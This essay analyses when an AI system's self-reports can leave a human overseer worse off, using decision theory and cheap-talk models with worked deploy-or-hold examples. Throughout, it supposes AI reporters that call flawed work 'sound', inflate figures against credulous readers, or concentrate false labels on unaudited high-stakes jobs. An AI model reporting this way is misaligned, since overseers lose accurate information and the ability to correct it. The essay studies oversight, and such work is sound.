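# Overseers with misspecified models of an AI reporter's incentives

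## When reading a report can leave an overseer worse off

The overseer of an AI system is a person or another model that follows the system's work and can approve, correct or stop it. Much of that work is too long or too specialised for anyone to inspect in full, so the overseer relies on what the system reports about it. For example, an agent might rewrite part of a code base overnight and file a summary, which an engineer reads in the morning before deciding whether to release the new version.

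An overseer reads an AI system's report with some idea of why the system writes what it writes. The statement "all tests pass" is good evidence that all tests pass if training rewarded accuracy, but weaker evidence if training rewarded summaries that engineers liked. If the overseer is wrong about the system's incentives, she can end up worse off, on average, than if she had read nothing from it.

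Economists and decision theorists studied this kind of problem long before it concerned machines, and their vocabulary carries over with small changes. The *overseer* is whoever receives a report and then chooses an action; economists call her the receiver. The *reporter*, their sender, is the AI system that knows more than she does and sends the report. What she cannot see, such as whether the code contains a serious flaw, is the state of the world, s. Before reading anything she gives each state a probability p(s), her prior. The *reporting strategy* σ(m | s) is the reporter's actual rule for what to say: the probability of report m when the state is s. The reporter's incentives matter to her because they shape σ. After the report she picks an action a and receives a payoff u(a, s). Bayes' rule takes her from the prior to a belief about the state:

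belief in s after report m = p(s) σ(m | s) ÷ Σ p(s′) σ(m | s′), with the sum running over all states s′.

The overseer cannot apply the rule without σ, because to get from the word "sound" to a probability that the work is sound, she has to know how often this reporter uses the word for unsound work. In the formula she uses her *model* of the reporter, which is the strategy or set of strategies she thinks it may be using. The model is *misspecified* if it gives no weight to the strategy actually in use. In the simplest case the overseer is *credulous* and takes the literal content of every report as true. *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication* (2023) has a similar setup, in which a sender encodes states into signals and a receiver decodes them, and it calls a receiver with inaccurate beliefs about the information environment a "biased decoder".

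### What Blackwell proved and what he assumed

David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) ranks sources of evidence, which it calls experiments, by what a decision-maker can achieve with them. An experiment α is more informative than β if she can attain with α every risk that she can attain with β. A reporter is an experiment because the chance of each report depends on the state of the world. Silence is an experiment with only one outcome. Anything the decision-maker can achieve after silence she can also achieve after a report, because she can ignore the report and choose the same action whatever it contains.

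Let a₀ be the overseer's best action on her prior alone. She can still choose a₀ after any report m, so her best action given m has an expected payoff, given m, at least as high as that of a₀. The same holds when both payoffs are averaged over the reports, weighted by each report's probability. The average for a₀ equals its expected payoff under the prior, because her beliefs after the various reports average back to the prior. Receiving a report that she understands therefore cannot lower her expected payoff, and raises it if some possible report would make another action better than a₀.

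Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that his way of comparing experiments agrees with an older one, and extended the result to experiments with infinitely many outcomes. A modern statement of the theorem, in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds the idea of garbling. If someone could produce experiment β by adding noise to experiment α, without looking at the state, then every Bayesian decision-maker weakly prefers α, whatever her prior and losses. The converse also holds. Enough noise makes any report as uninformative as silence, so every such decision-maker weakly prefers any report to silence. Philosophers call this last result Good's theorem, after I. J. Good's 1967 paper, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument in a 1931 article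 by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had it in an unpublished note.

Good's theorem assumes that the report is free, that reading it does not change how well the available actions turn out, and that the source stays fixed. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false when it is stated without premises. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) contains a game in which a receiver can lose by learning a fact before the sender communicates with her. Her payoff is 2 − 3μ when her belief μ is below one half, and 2μ otherwise. At μ = 0.5 she expects 1. A fact that moves her belief to 0.45 or 0.55 with equal chance leaves her with 0.65 or 1.10, an average of 0.875. The theorem does not rule out such a loss when the sender's behaviour depends on what the receiver already knows, because the source is then not fixed.

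The premise that fails for a misinformed overseer is a different one, and the usual formula for the value of a source hides it. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, apply Blackwell's framework to groups of language models that vote or debate, and they define the value of a source in the standard way. In the notation used here it reads:

value = Σ over reports m of [ the maximum over actions a of Σ over states s of u(a, s) σ(m | s) p(s) ].

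The formula adds up what the best action for each report earns. In it, σ determines how often each report arrives in each state, and the decision-maker also uses σ to choose her action. An overseer with a wrong model uses some other strategy, σ̂, to choose, but what she earns still depends on the true σ. The proof then fails at its first step, because the action that looks best under σ̂ after report m may earn less than a₀. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) explain in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* that Blackwell's guarantee depends on re-optimising the action at every posterior (the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the evidence), which a decision-maker who follows some other rule does not do.

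The *no-report baseline* is the overseer's expected payoff from a₀, the best action on her prior beliefs alone. A *harmful report* is one whose use gives her a lower true expected payoff than this baseline. In *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty*, Morris and Shin (1997) compared a choice made with no further information to a choice made after an experiment whose true joint distribution of states and messages the decision-maker does not know. They found that the experiment can lower the decision-maker's expected payoff as well as raise it. According to Callahan and Catanach (2026), in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, experimental designs that rank as the most informative can also do harm when the analyst's model is wrong, because they amplify its bias into confident mistakes.

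The word "true" in the definition of harm matters because the overseer can't detect the harm from her own calculations. If σ̂ is used in both places in the formula, Blackwell's theorem holds again within her model, so she always expects the report to leave her at least as well off as the baseline. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, distinguishes between scoring a decision-maker with wrong beliefs by those beliefs and scoring her by the correct ones. Some information is always at least as good as none when scored by her own beliefs, but it can be worse when scored by the correct ones. In his analysis, overreaction to honest evidence is enough to make it worse.

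### Deploy or hold

An example with illustrative numbers shows the size of the loss. An AI system's work is sound with probability 0.6. The overseer gains 1 if she deploys sound work, loses 3 if she deploys flawed work, and gets 0 if she holds the work back. If she believes the work is sound with probability μ, her expected payoff from deploying is μ − 3(1 − μ), or 4μ − 3, so she deploys only when μ is at least 0.75. With only her prior of 0.6, she would lose 0.6 on average by deploying. She therefore holds the work back and gets 0, which is the baseline without a report.

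Now the system reports on its own work. It always labels sound work "sound", and it labels flawed work "sound" with probability q and "flawed" otherwise. An overseer who believes the label deploys whenever she reads "sound". The work is sound six times in ten, and she gains 1. It is flawed four times in ten, and she then deploys it with probability q and loses 3. Her expected payoff is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3)q = 0.6 − 1.2q.

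| q | Correct belief after "sound" | Payoff to an overseer who believes the label | Payoff to an overseer who knows q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |

With an honest reporter, the credulous overseer does as well as someone who can see the state directly. She breaks even at q = 0.5, where the correct belief after "sound" equals her threshold, and above that the report harms her. At q = 1 all work gets the same label, so the label carries no information, and she loses 0.6, just as if she deployed everything without reading the report. An overseer who knows q gets the larger of 0.6 − 1.2q and 0. When q is above 0.5, her best option is to ignore the report, unless she can audit the work behind it.

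In the row for q = 0.8, the report is strictly more informative than silence. The label "flawed" is conclusive, and "sound" raises the correct belief from 0.60 to 0.65. An overseer who believes the label still loses 0.36, because she becomes certain after "sound" when her belief should rise by only five percentage points.

For a prior p that the work is sound, a gain G from deploying sound work and a loss L from deploying flawed work, the credulous overseer breaks even when the reporter approves flawed work with probability q = pG ÷ ((1 − p)L). Raising the loss from 3 to 12 lowers the break-even point from 0.5 to 0.125, so a reporter that mislabels one flawed job in eight cancels the benefit of its honest labels. If the loss stays at 3 and the prior rises to 0.8, the formula gives 1.33, which is above any possible probability. At that prior the overseer would have deployed without a report,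 for a baseline of 0.2, so wrongly approving flawed work doesn't change her decision. Credulity is therefore harmless at that prior with this kind of reporter, because a report can only do harm by changing what the overseer would otherwise have done.

Few overseers believe every report. Suppose this one has an estimate q̂ of q and applies Bayes' rule correctly with it. She deploys on "sound" if 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4q̂) is at least 0.75, that is, if q̂ is at most 0.5. She always holds on "flawed". An error in her estimate therefore changes her decision only if q̂ and q fall on opposite sides of 0.5. If she estimates q at 0.4 when it is 0.1, she is off by thirty points but still correctly deploys on "sound", for an expected payoff of 0.48. If she estimates it at 0.45 when it is 0.55, she is off by only ten points but deploys when she should hold, for an expected loss of 0.06. With the same estimate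 and a true q of 0.95, the expected loss is 0.54.

An overseer who is unsure of q acts on the average of the values she thinks possible. If the true value is among them, her model is not misspecified. Blackwell's guarantee then holds on average over those values, provided she weighs them correctly, but not for each value separately. For example, when the reporter's q is 0.8, an overseer whose average is 0.3 loses the same 0.36 as a credulous one.

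### Falling short and falling below

An overseer who is too suspicious can waste a useful report. Suppose the true q is 0.2 and she estimates it at 0.7. She holds whatever the label and gets 0, while an overseer who knew q would get 0.36. She is still no worse off than if the report had never arrived. The credulous overseer facing a q of 0.8 also falls 0.36 short of what she would get if she knew q. But knowing q would only get her 0 in that case, so she ends up with -0.36, which is worse than having no report.

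Iqbal and Rainforth's analysis separates these losses. They study data that an outsider will act on by his own rule, and they split the expected loss into two parts. The first is the loss that would remain if someone acted on the same data in the best possible way. The second, which they call the incompatibility cost, is the extra loss from using the outsider's rule instead of the best one. For an overseer with a wrong model, it is her extra loss compared with a colleague who reads the same reports through the right model. It is never negative. A report is harmful exactly when its incompatibility cost exceeds the amount by which it would have improved on the baseline for that colleague. In the suspicious case both amounts are 0.36, so the report leaves the overseer neither better nor worse off. In the credulous case the report would not have helped the colleague, so the whole incompatibility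 cost is a net loss.

Shortfalls can be large even without deception. Iqbal and Rainforth simulated a manufacturer who inspects a batch of goods before a consumer decides whether to accept it. The consumer expects more bad batches than the manufacturer does, suspects particular parts of the batch, and accepts only when at least 80 per cent sure that it is good. When the manufacturer inspected only until it had made up its own mind, the consumer accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the batches, and the manufacturer's mean loss, including the goods destroyed in testing, was 0.648. An inspection policy trained on the consumer's actual rule reduced that to 0.265. The parallel is loose, because the consumer has an unusual prior and is cautious but does not have a wrong view of the source. In both cases, though, good evidence is wasted because it cannot persuade the person who receives it.

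In the deploy-or-hold example, small errors about q do little damage, since the loss from an error that leads the overseer to deploy wrongly is at most 1.2 times the size of the error. In richer problems small errors can do more damage, even when the overseer reads the new report perfectly. Kornemann (2026), in *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners*, studies people who already rely on other sources and misread those. His example is an investor who sees the return on one asset and the average return of a two-asset market, and who wrongly thinks that reported returns on asset 1 exceed what she can earn on it. Suppose she imagines an overstatement of a quarter and both true returns are 1. She then puts asset 1 at 0.80 and asset 2, correctly, at 1.00. If she now receives an accurate report of the sum of the two returns, which she understands completely, her estimates move to about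 0.79 and 1.17 by Kornemann's formula. Their total is closer to the truth but each of them is further from it, so she invests worse than before. The harm in his example persists however small the original misreading is. In his model, an added source that she understands can do such harm only when there are several quantities to learn about, and even then a provider who knows exactly how she reads her other sources can design one that does not.

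## Kinds of wrong model, and which of them can do harm

In the deploy-or-hold example, a small error about the reporter could do harm even where a large one could be harmless. A better way to judge harm than the size of the error is to compare the overseer's belief about the work after the report with her prior and with the belief she would reach if she knew the true reporting strategy.

### The main kinds of error

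We can compare the kinds of wrong model using the reporter with a q of 0.8, which labels four in five flawed jobs "sound". An overseer with a correct model of this reporter would assign a probability of 0.65 to the work being sound after the label "sound", and 0 after "flawed".

A credulous overseer's belief goes to 1 after "sound" and to 0 after "flawed".

An overseer may know that the reporter leans towards approval but misjudge q, the size of that bias. If she puts q at 0.3, her belief after "sound" is 0.83, and if she puts it at 0.95, her belief is 0.61. She may also misjudge the direction of the bias. Suppose she thinks the reporter is over-cautious and flags every flawed job and half of the sound ones. She would then treat "sound" as conclusive, as the credulous overseer does, and her belief after "flawed" would be 0.43 when it should be 0.

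The overseer may misjudge the system's competence rather than its motives. Suppose the system reports its test results faithfully, but its tests catch only two flaws in ten and she believes they catch nine. Her q̂ is then 0.1, and her belief after "sound" is 0.94. A system that hides the flaws it finds and one that fails to find them can have the same reporting strategy, in which case they do her the same harm in a single decision.

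Cursedness is a subtler mistake. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, model players who predict correctly how often others take each action but underestimate how far those actions depend on what the others know. A cursed overseer knows that this reporter writes "sound" on 92 per cent of jobs. She thinks that with probability χ it writes the label at that rate whatever the state, and that otherwise it follows its true strategy:

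σ̂(m | s) = (1 − χ) σ(m | s) + χ P(m), where P(m) is the overall frequency of report m.

Putting this into Bayes' rule leaves the denominator as P(m), so her belief after any report is (1 − χ) times the correct belief plus χ times her prior. With χ at one half, her belief is 0.63 after "sound" and 0.30 after "flawed".

Philippe Jehiel's work on analogy-based expectations describes people who know how others behave on average across a class of situations but not how they behave in each one. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) applies this idea to show how a player whose understanding of the other side is coarse, though correct on average, draws wrong inferences that the other side can exploit. Suppose someone audits three quarters of the reporter's jobs, and the reporter can tell which. Its q is 0.2 on the audited jobs and 0.8 on the rest. The overseer knows only the average,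 0.35, so she deploys on "sound" everywhere. She earns 0.36 per audited job and loses 0.36 per unaudited job, for an average gain of 0.18, as she expects. But if the stakes on unaudited jobs are five times as high, she loses 0.18 on average. A correct average protects her only if the reporter does not concentrate its false labels on the jobs with the highest stakes.

An overseer can also take "sound" as a sign of flawed work and "flawed" as a sign of sound work. The table pairs each of these overseers with the same reporter, on a job where the reporter's q is 0.8.

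| Overseer's model | Belief after "sound" | Belief after "flawed" | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Credulous | 1.00 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Bias too small (q̂ = 0.3) | 0.83 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Bias too large (q̂ = 0.95) | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias in the wrong direction | 1.00 | 0.43 | −0.36 |
| Competence overrated (q̂ = 0.1) | 0.94 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Cursed (χ = 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0 |
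| Coarse (knows only the average q) | 0.81 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Fully reversed | 0 | 1.00 | −0.24 |

### Wrong models and inaccurate priors

An overseer whose model gives some weight to the true strategy can still lose by acting on it, but she can recover. Suppose she assigns probability 0.9 to q = 0.1 and probability 0.1 to the true value, q = 0.8. Her average estimate of q is 0.17, so at first she deploys when the label is "sound". If the first two flawed jobs she learns about were both labelled "sound", the odds on the true value rise from 1:9 to 64:9, her average estimate rises to 0.71, and she stops deploying. An overseer who is certain that q = 0.1 has to treat the same two labels as a one-in-a-hundred coincidence.

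The overseer's prior about the work itself may also be inaccurate, and that can make a report more valuable. *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication* gives the example of a British driver at a German parking garage. The right-hand gate is the entrance at 80 per cent of garages, but she thinks it is the entrance at only 20 per cent, so without signs she would choose the left-hand gate. If choosing the entrance is worth 1 and the exit 0, she would get 0.2 on average without the signs and 1 with them if she reads German. The signs are then worth 0.8 to her, but only 0.2 to a driver who also reads German and has accurate expectations.

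An inaccurate prior can also do harm when the overseer understands the reporter perfectly. Suppose q is 0.6 and she knows it, but she thinks 70 per cent of the work is sound when the true figure is 60. Without a report she would hold. After "sound" her belief is 0.80, above the threshold of 0.75, so she deploys. The correct belief is 0.71, and she loses 0.12 on average. The rest of this section assumes that her prior about the work is accurate, so any harm comes from how she reads the report.

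### The segment between the prior and the correct belief

In the table, the overseers who stay at the baseline hold beliefs between the prior and the correct belief after every report. More generally, if an overseer's belief after each report lies on the straight line from her prior to the correct belief, the reports cannot leave her worse off on average than if she had received none, whatever decision she faces.

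Let U(a, b) be the expected payoff of action a at belief b. It is linear in b because it is a sum of payoffs weighted by probabilities. After report m, let the correct belief be π and the overseer's belief be (1 − λ)p + λπ, with λ between 0 and 1. She chooses the action a that is best at her own belief. As before, a₀ is the best action at the prior.

1. Since a is at least as good as a₀ at her belief, linearity gives (1 − λ)[U(a, p) − U(a₀, p)] + λ[U(a, π) − U(a₀, π)] ≥ 0.
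2. The first bracket is zero or negative, because a₀ is best at the prior. If λ is above zero, the second bracket must then be zero or positive, so a does at least as well as a₀ at the correct belief. If λ is zero, she has not changed her mind and keeps a₀.
3. Averaged over reports with their true frequencies, the correct beliefs return to the prior, so her true expected payoff is at least U(a₀, p), the baseline.

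The proof holds for any number of states and actions, and λ may differ between reports. It applies to a cursed overseer, whose λ is always 1 − χ, so cursedness is harmless here. The proof covers a decision made after the report by someone who knows the payoff of each action in each state. Cursed bidders do lose money in auctions, where winning shows that others valued the object less, but the proof doesn't apply to them because they learn that they have won only after bidding.

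With two states a belief is one number, and the overseer's belief can leave the segment between the prior and the correct belief in two ways. It can go past the correct belief, which is *over-reaction*, or it can move to the other side of the prior. Either way, if a decision's threshold falls in the gap between her belief and the segment, she will choose the wrong action, because the other action is best at both the prior and the correct belief.

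For example, when a credulous overseer faces a reporter with a q of 0.4, the correct belief after "sound" is 0.79 and hers is 1. With a threshold of 0.75, her error does no harm, because she would deploy with either belief. If the loss from flawed work rises from 3 to 9, while the reporter and her view of it stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.9, which is between the two beliefs. She still deploys, and her expected payoff drops from 0.12 to −0.84.

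When the reporter has only two possible reports, such a decision always leaves her worse off overall, because the other report cannot make up the loss. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) prove the two-report result for any number of states in *The Perils of Overreaction*: an agent is safe in every decision problem if and only if her beliefs stay on the segment after both reports. *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication* gives a version for two states that also covers an inaccurate prior. If the agent responds to the signal at all, her beliefs after the two signals must lie within the range of the two correct beliefs, and in the right order.

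With more than two possible reports, an overseer can over-react somewhat without being worse off than if she had no reports. Suppose a system gives its work grades of A, B and C equally often, and 90 per cent of A work, 60 per cent of B work and none of C work is sound. An overseer who thinks 70 per cent of B work is sound will wrongly deploy it if her threshold is between 60 and 70 per cent. But A work exceeds that threshold by at least 20 percentage points, while B work falls short by at most 10. She would do better if she read B correctly, but she still does better than an overseer who gets no grades.

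### How large the harm can be

Von Beringe and Whitmeyer study the worst case by adding an adversary. An agent sees a signal and updates her beliefs. The adversary knows her updating rule but not what she saw, and offers her a menu of actions, which she may decline for a payoff of zero. In their main setting, which excludes cases like the three grades, an agent who over-reacts to even one signal can lose any amount, because the adversary can find an action that looks good only at her exaggerated belief and then multiply its payoffs. An agent who under-reacts to every signal never has a negative average payoff, whatever the menu. AI systems do not usually set their overseers' payoffs, but an AI that drafts the options its overseer chooses between has some of the adversary's power.

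Occasional misreadings can be enough to do harm. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer also consider a version of Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmatory bias, in which a person sometimes mistakes one signal for another. They find that any chance of such a mistake leaves her open to exploitation. Suppose an honest system labels everything correctly, but an engineer skimming the summaries reads "flawed" as "sound" one time in a hundred. If she gains 1 from sound work and loses L from flawed work, her expected payoff is 0.6 − 0.004L. When L is above 150, she would do better without the summaries.

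People can infer too much or too little from evidence. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer cite a 2019 review by Daniel Benjamin, which found that people mostly infer too little in experiments that state the prior and the signal explicitly. They contrast this with surveys in which professional forecasters, households and investors over-react to news, and they find it plausible that complexity explains the difference. An overseer of an AI system is closer to the second group, since nobody tells her the AI's reporting strategy.

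Over-reaction may also depend on how rare a report is. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) analyses agents who over-react to surprises. If a signal becomes rarer by the same factor in every state, Bayes' rule gives the same belief as before, because the relative probabilities have not changed. But these agents move as far from their original ranking of the options as they did before, or further. An overseer of this type would over-react to a warning just because she seldom sees one.

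### When suspicion is safe

An overseer whose suspicion only makes her discount the report stays on the segment. After a report of "sound", her belief is below the correct one but no lower than her prior.

Discounting from the label's literal meaning may not be enough, though. Suppose the overseer distrusts the label and moves only halfway from her prior to its literal meaning, from 0.6 to 0.8. The correct belief after "sound" is below 0.8 whenever q is above 0.375, so against such a reporter she still over-reacts. At a q of 0.8 she deploys and loses the full 0.36. If she moved only 30 per cent of the way, she would reach 0.72 and hold. How much scepticism is enough depends on the reporter. When reports are numerical, an overseer who subtracts too much for inflation can also end up with an estimate that is too low.

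Suspicion becomes dangerous when an overseer is so sure the labels are backwards that she holds work labelled "sound" and deploys work labelled "flawed". If flawed work gets the label "flawed" with probability 1 − q, her expected payoff is −1.2(1 − q). She does worst with a perfectly honest reporter, losing 1.2. This is twice what a credulous overseer loses with a reporter that approves everything.

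A partial version of this is easier to imagine. An engineer might think that a reporter boasts when it has something to hide, and that one that admits to problems has probably done careful work. Suppose she believes it writes "sound" on 90 per cent of its flawed work but on only 45 per cent of its sound work. Her belief that the work is sound then falls to 0.43 after "sound" and rises to 0.89 after "flawed", so she deploys the work it called flawed. If the reporter's actual q is 0.2, she loses 0.96 per job on average. She has taken account of incentives and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but her model has the labels the wrong way round.

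*Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication* shows that with two states and two signals, a reversed reading cannot help in any decision problem, provided the agent's prior lies between the two correct beliefs. Over-reaction can help, as when the credulous overseer gains from a reporter with a low q. Trust can also lead to a reversed reading, as in the paper's example of a traveller who believes a stranger's lie about whether to turn left or right. In the deploy-or-hold example, a credulous overseer facing a system that swaps the two labels would lose the same 1.2 as an overseer who thinks an honest system swaps them.

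### Whether better reports help

An overseer whose belief stays on the segment between her prior and the correct belief does at least as well on average with a report as with silence, but a more informative report can still leave her worse off than a less informative one. Whitmeyer gives an example with two equally likely states. One action always yields 0. The other yields 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad state, so it is worth taking when the probability of the good state is above 0.6. The decision-maker moves halfway from her prior to the correct belief, as a cursed overseer with χ = 1/2 does.

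First she has a source with two outcomes. A third of the time it shows that the state is bad, and otherwise the correct belief in the good state is 0.75. After the favourable outcome her own belief is 0.625, so she takes the risky action, and her expected payoff from the source is 5. A more informative source splits the favourable outcome into two equally likely ones, with correct beliefs of 0.625 and 0.875. She should take the risky action after both, but after the weaker one her belief reaches only 0.5625, so she declines. Her expected payoff falls by 0.42 to 4.58, which is still well above the baseline of 0.

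Whitmeyer proves that this problem is general. He considers updating rules that *systematically distort* beliefs, in which the belief a person reaches depends only on the correct belief and not on other features of the source. Within this class, Bayes' law is the only rule under which more information never hurts and any real improvement in information helps in at least one decision problem. Without the second requirement, when there are two states, more information also never hurts a person who reads moderate evidence correctly but refuses to go below one fixed belief or above another. Whitmeyer also constructs an exception outside the class, in which those limits widen as the source becomes more informative.

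The cursed decision-maker never sees the loss when she judges by her own beliefs. Whitmeyer also identifies the rules in this class that make more information look better when judged by the person's own beliefs, with a real improvement in at least one decision. They are the rules that stretch or shift every correct belief by one fixed linear formula, such as moving halfway to the correct belief. How much a report conveys therefore depends on its reader as well as its source, and Braghieri's *Meaningful Information* develops measures of information that account for both.

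Iqbal and Rainforth give an exact condition for a fixed decision rule. It applies when there are finitely many states and the rule depends only on the correct belief, though the rule may use that belief badly. Plot the true expected payoff from following the rule against the correct belief. More informative data never hurt if and only if this curve is convex, so that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. (They state the condition for losses, where the curve must be concave.)

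In the deploy-or-hold example, an overseer who over-reacts might deploy once the correct belief reaches 0.65 instead of 0.75. Her payoff curve is flat at 0, drops to −0.4 at 0.65, and then climbs to 1. She loses money on average after any report that leaves the correct belief between 0.65 and 0.75. An overseer who under-reacts might wait until 0.85. Her curve is flat at 0 and then jumps to 0.4, so no report can take her expected payoff below the baseline of 0. But the jump also makes her curve non-convex, so a finer report can leave her worse off than a coarser one. If a report takes the correct belief to 0.85, she deploys and her expected payoff is 0.4. If a finer report takes it to 0.8 with probability 3/4 and to 1 otherwise, she deploys only in the second case and her expected payoff is 0.25.

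Iqbal and Rainforth point out that when it is unclear who will act on the data, averaging the curves of the possible decision-makers can smooth out their jumps. More information may then help on average, even though it could hurt under each decision-maker's rule separately, as long as the data reveal nothing about whose rule will apply.

A reporter with its own aims can choose how informative to be. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who repeatedly designs signals to influence a receiver. The receiver moves only a fixed fraction α of the way from her prior to the correct belief, and the sender does not know α at first. The paper proves that no signalling scheme can leave the receiver worse off on average than she would be without persuasion. The proof is the segment argument with the same λ for every report.

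The receiver can gain or lose when the sender misunderstands her. In one of their examples, she can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or take one of two risky actions, and the sender prefers the riskier one. When α is 0.2, a sender who thinks she updates fully designs a scheme that never persuades her to act, so she gets 0. A sender who knows α gives her stronger evidence, and she gets 0.33. When α is one third, she does better with the mistaken sender, getting 0.30 instead of 0.25, because the informed sender gives her only just enough evidence to act.

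In their model the sender publicly commits to a signalling scheme before each round, so the receiver always discounts from the correct belief for that scheme. An AI system's overseer usually has no such commitment to rely on. If the system begins to approve more flawed work and she does not notice, the correct belief after "sound" moves back towards her prior while her own belief stays the same. A discount that used to keep her belief on the segment can then leave it outside.

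## Overseers who take reports at face value

The credulous overseer in the deploy-or-hold example faced a reporter with a fixed q. A reporter that gains from being believed can choose how much to exaggerate, and the best amount depends on how many of its readers are credulous. Economists have worked out that amount for numerical reports, starting with the case in which no reader is credulous.

### Bias without deception

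Suppose an AI agent is about to start a long job, and an overseer has to decide how many hours to wait before checking on it. The right number is x, which the agent knows but she doesn't. If she chooses y, her loss is (y − x)², so checking an hour too early is as bad as checking an hour too late. The agent's training rewarded long uninterrupted runs, and its loss is (y − x − b)². The reporter's *bias* is b, the distance between the action the reporter wants and the action best for the overseer.

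Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a biased sender (here, the agent) can convey to a receiver (the overseer) who knows b and reasons correctly, when the choice of message doesn't itself affect payoffs. In every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), the agent in effect divides the range of x into intervals and reports only which interval x lies in. The overseer can't rely on exact figures, because if she believed them the agent would add b to each one. She can believe a coarse report, because claiming the next interval up would move her further than the agent wants. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

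If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 1/8, there can be at most two intervals, which meet at 1/4. The overseer chooses the middle of whichever interval the agent names, and her expected loss is 0.036. Without a report, it would be 0.083, the variance of x. Once b reaches 1/4, the agent can convey nothing, and the overseer's expected loss is again 0.083.

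The agent does not deceive her in any of these cases, since her action after each report equals the average x for that report. The bias only makes the reports less informative, which hurts the agent too. Its expected loss is always hers plus b², so both would do better if it could commit to reporting x exactly.

### How much a reporter exaggerates when some overseers believe it

*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) and *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) add credulous receivers to this model. With probability α the overseer is credulous and sets y equal to the reported number m. Otherwise she is sophisticated, meaning she knows the reporter's strategy and uses it to infer x from m. The reporter knows α but not which kind of overseer it faces. For now, x has no upper or lower limit.

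The distance between what a report literally says and the true state is its *inflation*. The equilibrium amount follows in four steps.

1. Suppose sophisticated overseers expect the reporter to add a fixed amount k to the true figure. After a report of m they choose m − k, while credulous overseers choose m.
2. In state x, the reporter's expected loss from sending m is (1 − α)(m − k − x − b)² + α(m − x − b)².
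3. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to m is zero. This first-order condition is (1 − α)(m − k − x − b) + α(m − x − b) = 0, which gives m = x + b + (1 − α)k.
4. The sophisticated overseers' expectation is correct only if m = x + k. So k = b + (1 − α)k, and k = b/α.

The reporter therefore sends x + b/α. In the two papers, the reporter may use any rule that gives each state a different report. The first-order condition is then a differential equation, and x + b/α is its linear solution.

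The third step also shows how the inflation builds up. If no overseer corrected for exaggeration, the reporter would add only b. If the sophisticated overseers then subtracted b, the reporter's best reply would be to add b + (1 − α)b, and so on. With b = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the successive amounts are 0.2, 0.38 and 0.54, approaching 2.

Credulous overseers limit how much the agent inflates its reports. When the inflation is 2 hours, they leave the agent alone for 1.8 hours longer than it wants, while sophisticated overseers stop it 0.2 hours earlier than it wants. A slightly higher report would bring the nine in ten overseers who are sophisticated closer to the agent's ideal and push the credulous ones further past it. With squared losses, these two effects cancel, because 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 1.8. If credulous overseers are rarer, the agent misleads each of them by more before the effects cancel.

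Sophisticated overseers learn x exactly, because each x leads to a different report and they know how much to subtract. They do better than Crawford and Sobel's receivers, who learn only an interval, because the credulous overseers take reports literally, so exaggerating further would leave the reporter worse off.

A reporter may also address many overseers at once and care only about their average response, like a financial analyst who wants the whole market to buy. Kartik and colleagues find that it sends the same report, x + b/α. The average action is then α(x + b/α) + (1 − α)x = x + b, which is what the reporter wants. Its loss is therefore zero, however few of its readers are credulous, whereas a reporter that faces a single overseer of unknown type has an average loss of b²(1/α − 1), or 0.36 in the example, and would gain if it were more likely to be believed.

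### The comparison with no report

In the model, a report leaves a credulous overseer worse off than no report when b/α is greater than the standard deviation of x. Without a report, the overseer's best choice is the mean of x, and her expected loss is the variance of x. A credulous overseer who gets a report loses (b/α)² every time.

The table gives the losses when b is 0.2 and the standard deviation of x is 1, so the loss without a report is also 1. Sophisticated overseers lose nothing, so the average loss over both kinds is α × (b/α)², or b²/α.

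| Probability of credulity (α) | Inflation (b/α) | Loss of a credulous overseer | Average loss over both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.04 | 5 | 25 | 1 |

Credulous overseers do worse as their share of all overseers, α, falls. They do well when everyone is credulous, but at α = 0.2 their loss is the same as it would be with no report, and at α = 0.1 it is four times as large. The average loss across both kinds of overseer doesn't reach the no-report level until α falls to 0.04. Between 0.04 and 0.2, someone who measured only the average would find the reports useful, although the credulous overseers would be better off without them.

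Even a harmful reporter helps a credulous overseer in some cases, because when x is far from its mean, she also makes large errors without a report. If x is normally distributed, the report brings her closer to the right action in 69 per cent of cases at α = 0.5, and in about 5 per cent at α = 0.1.

### When the scale has a top

These large exaggerations are possible because x has no upper limit. Ottaviani and Squintani study the case where x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and U. When x is near U, x + b/α would be greater than U, which even a credulous overseer knows is impossible. They find an equilibrium in which the reporter's inflated reports reveal low states exactly, while high states are pooled.

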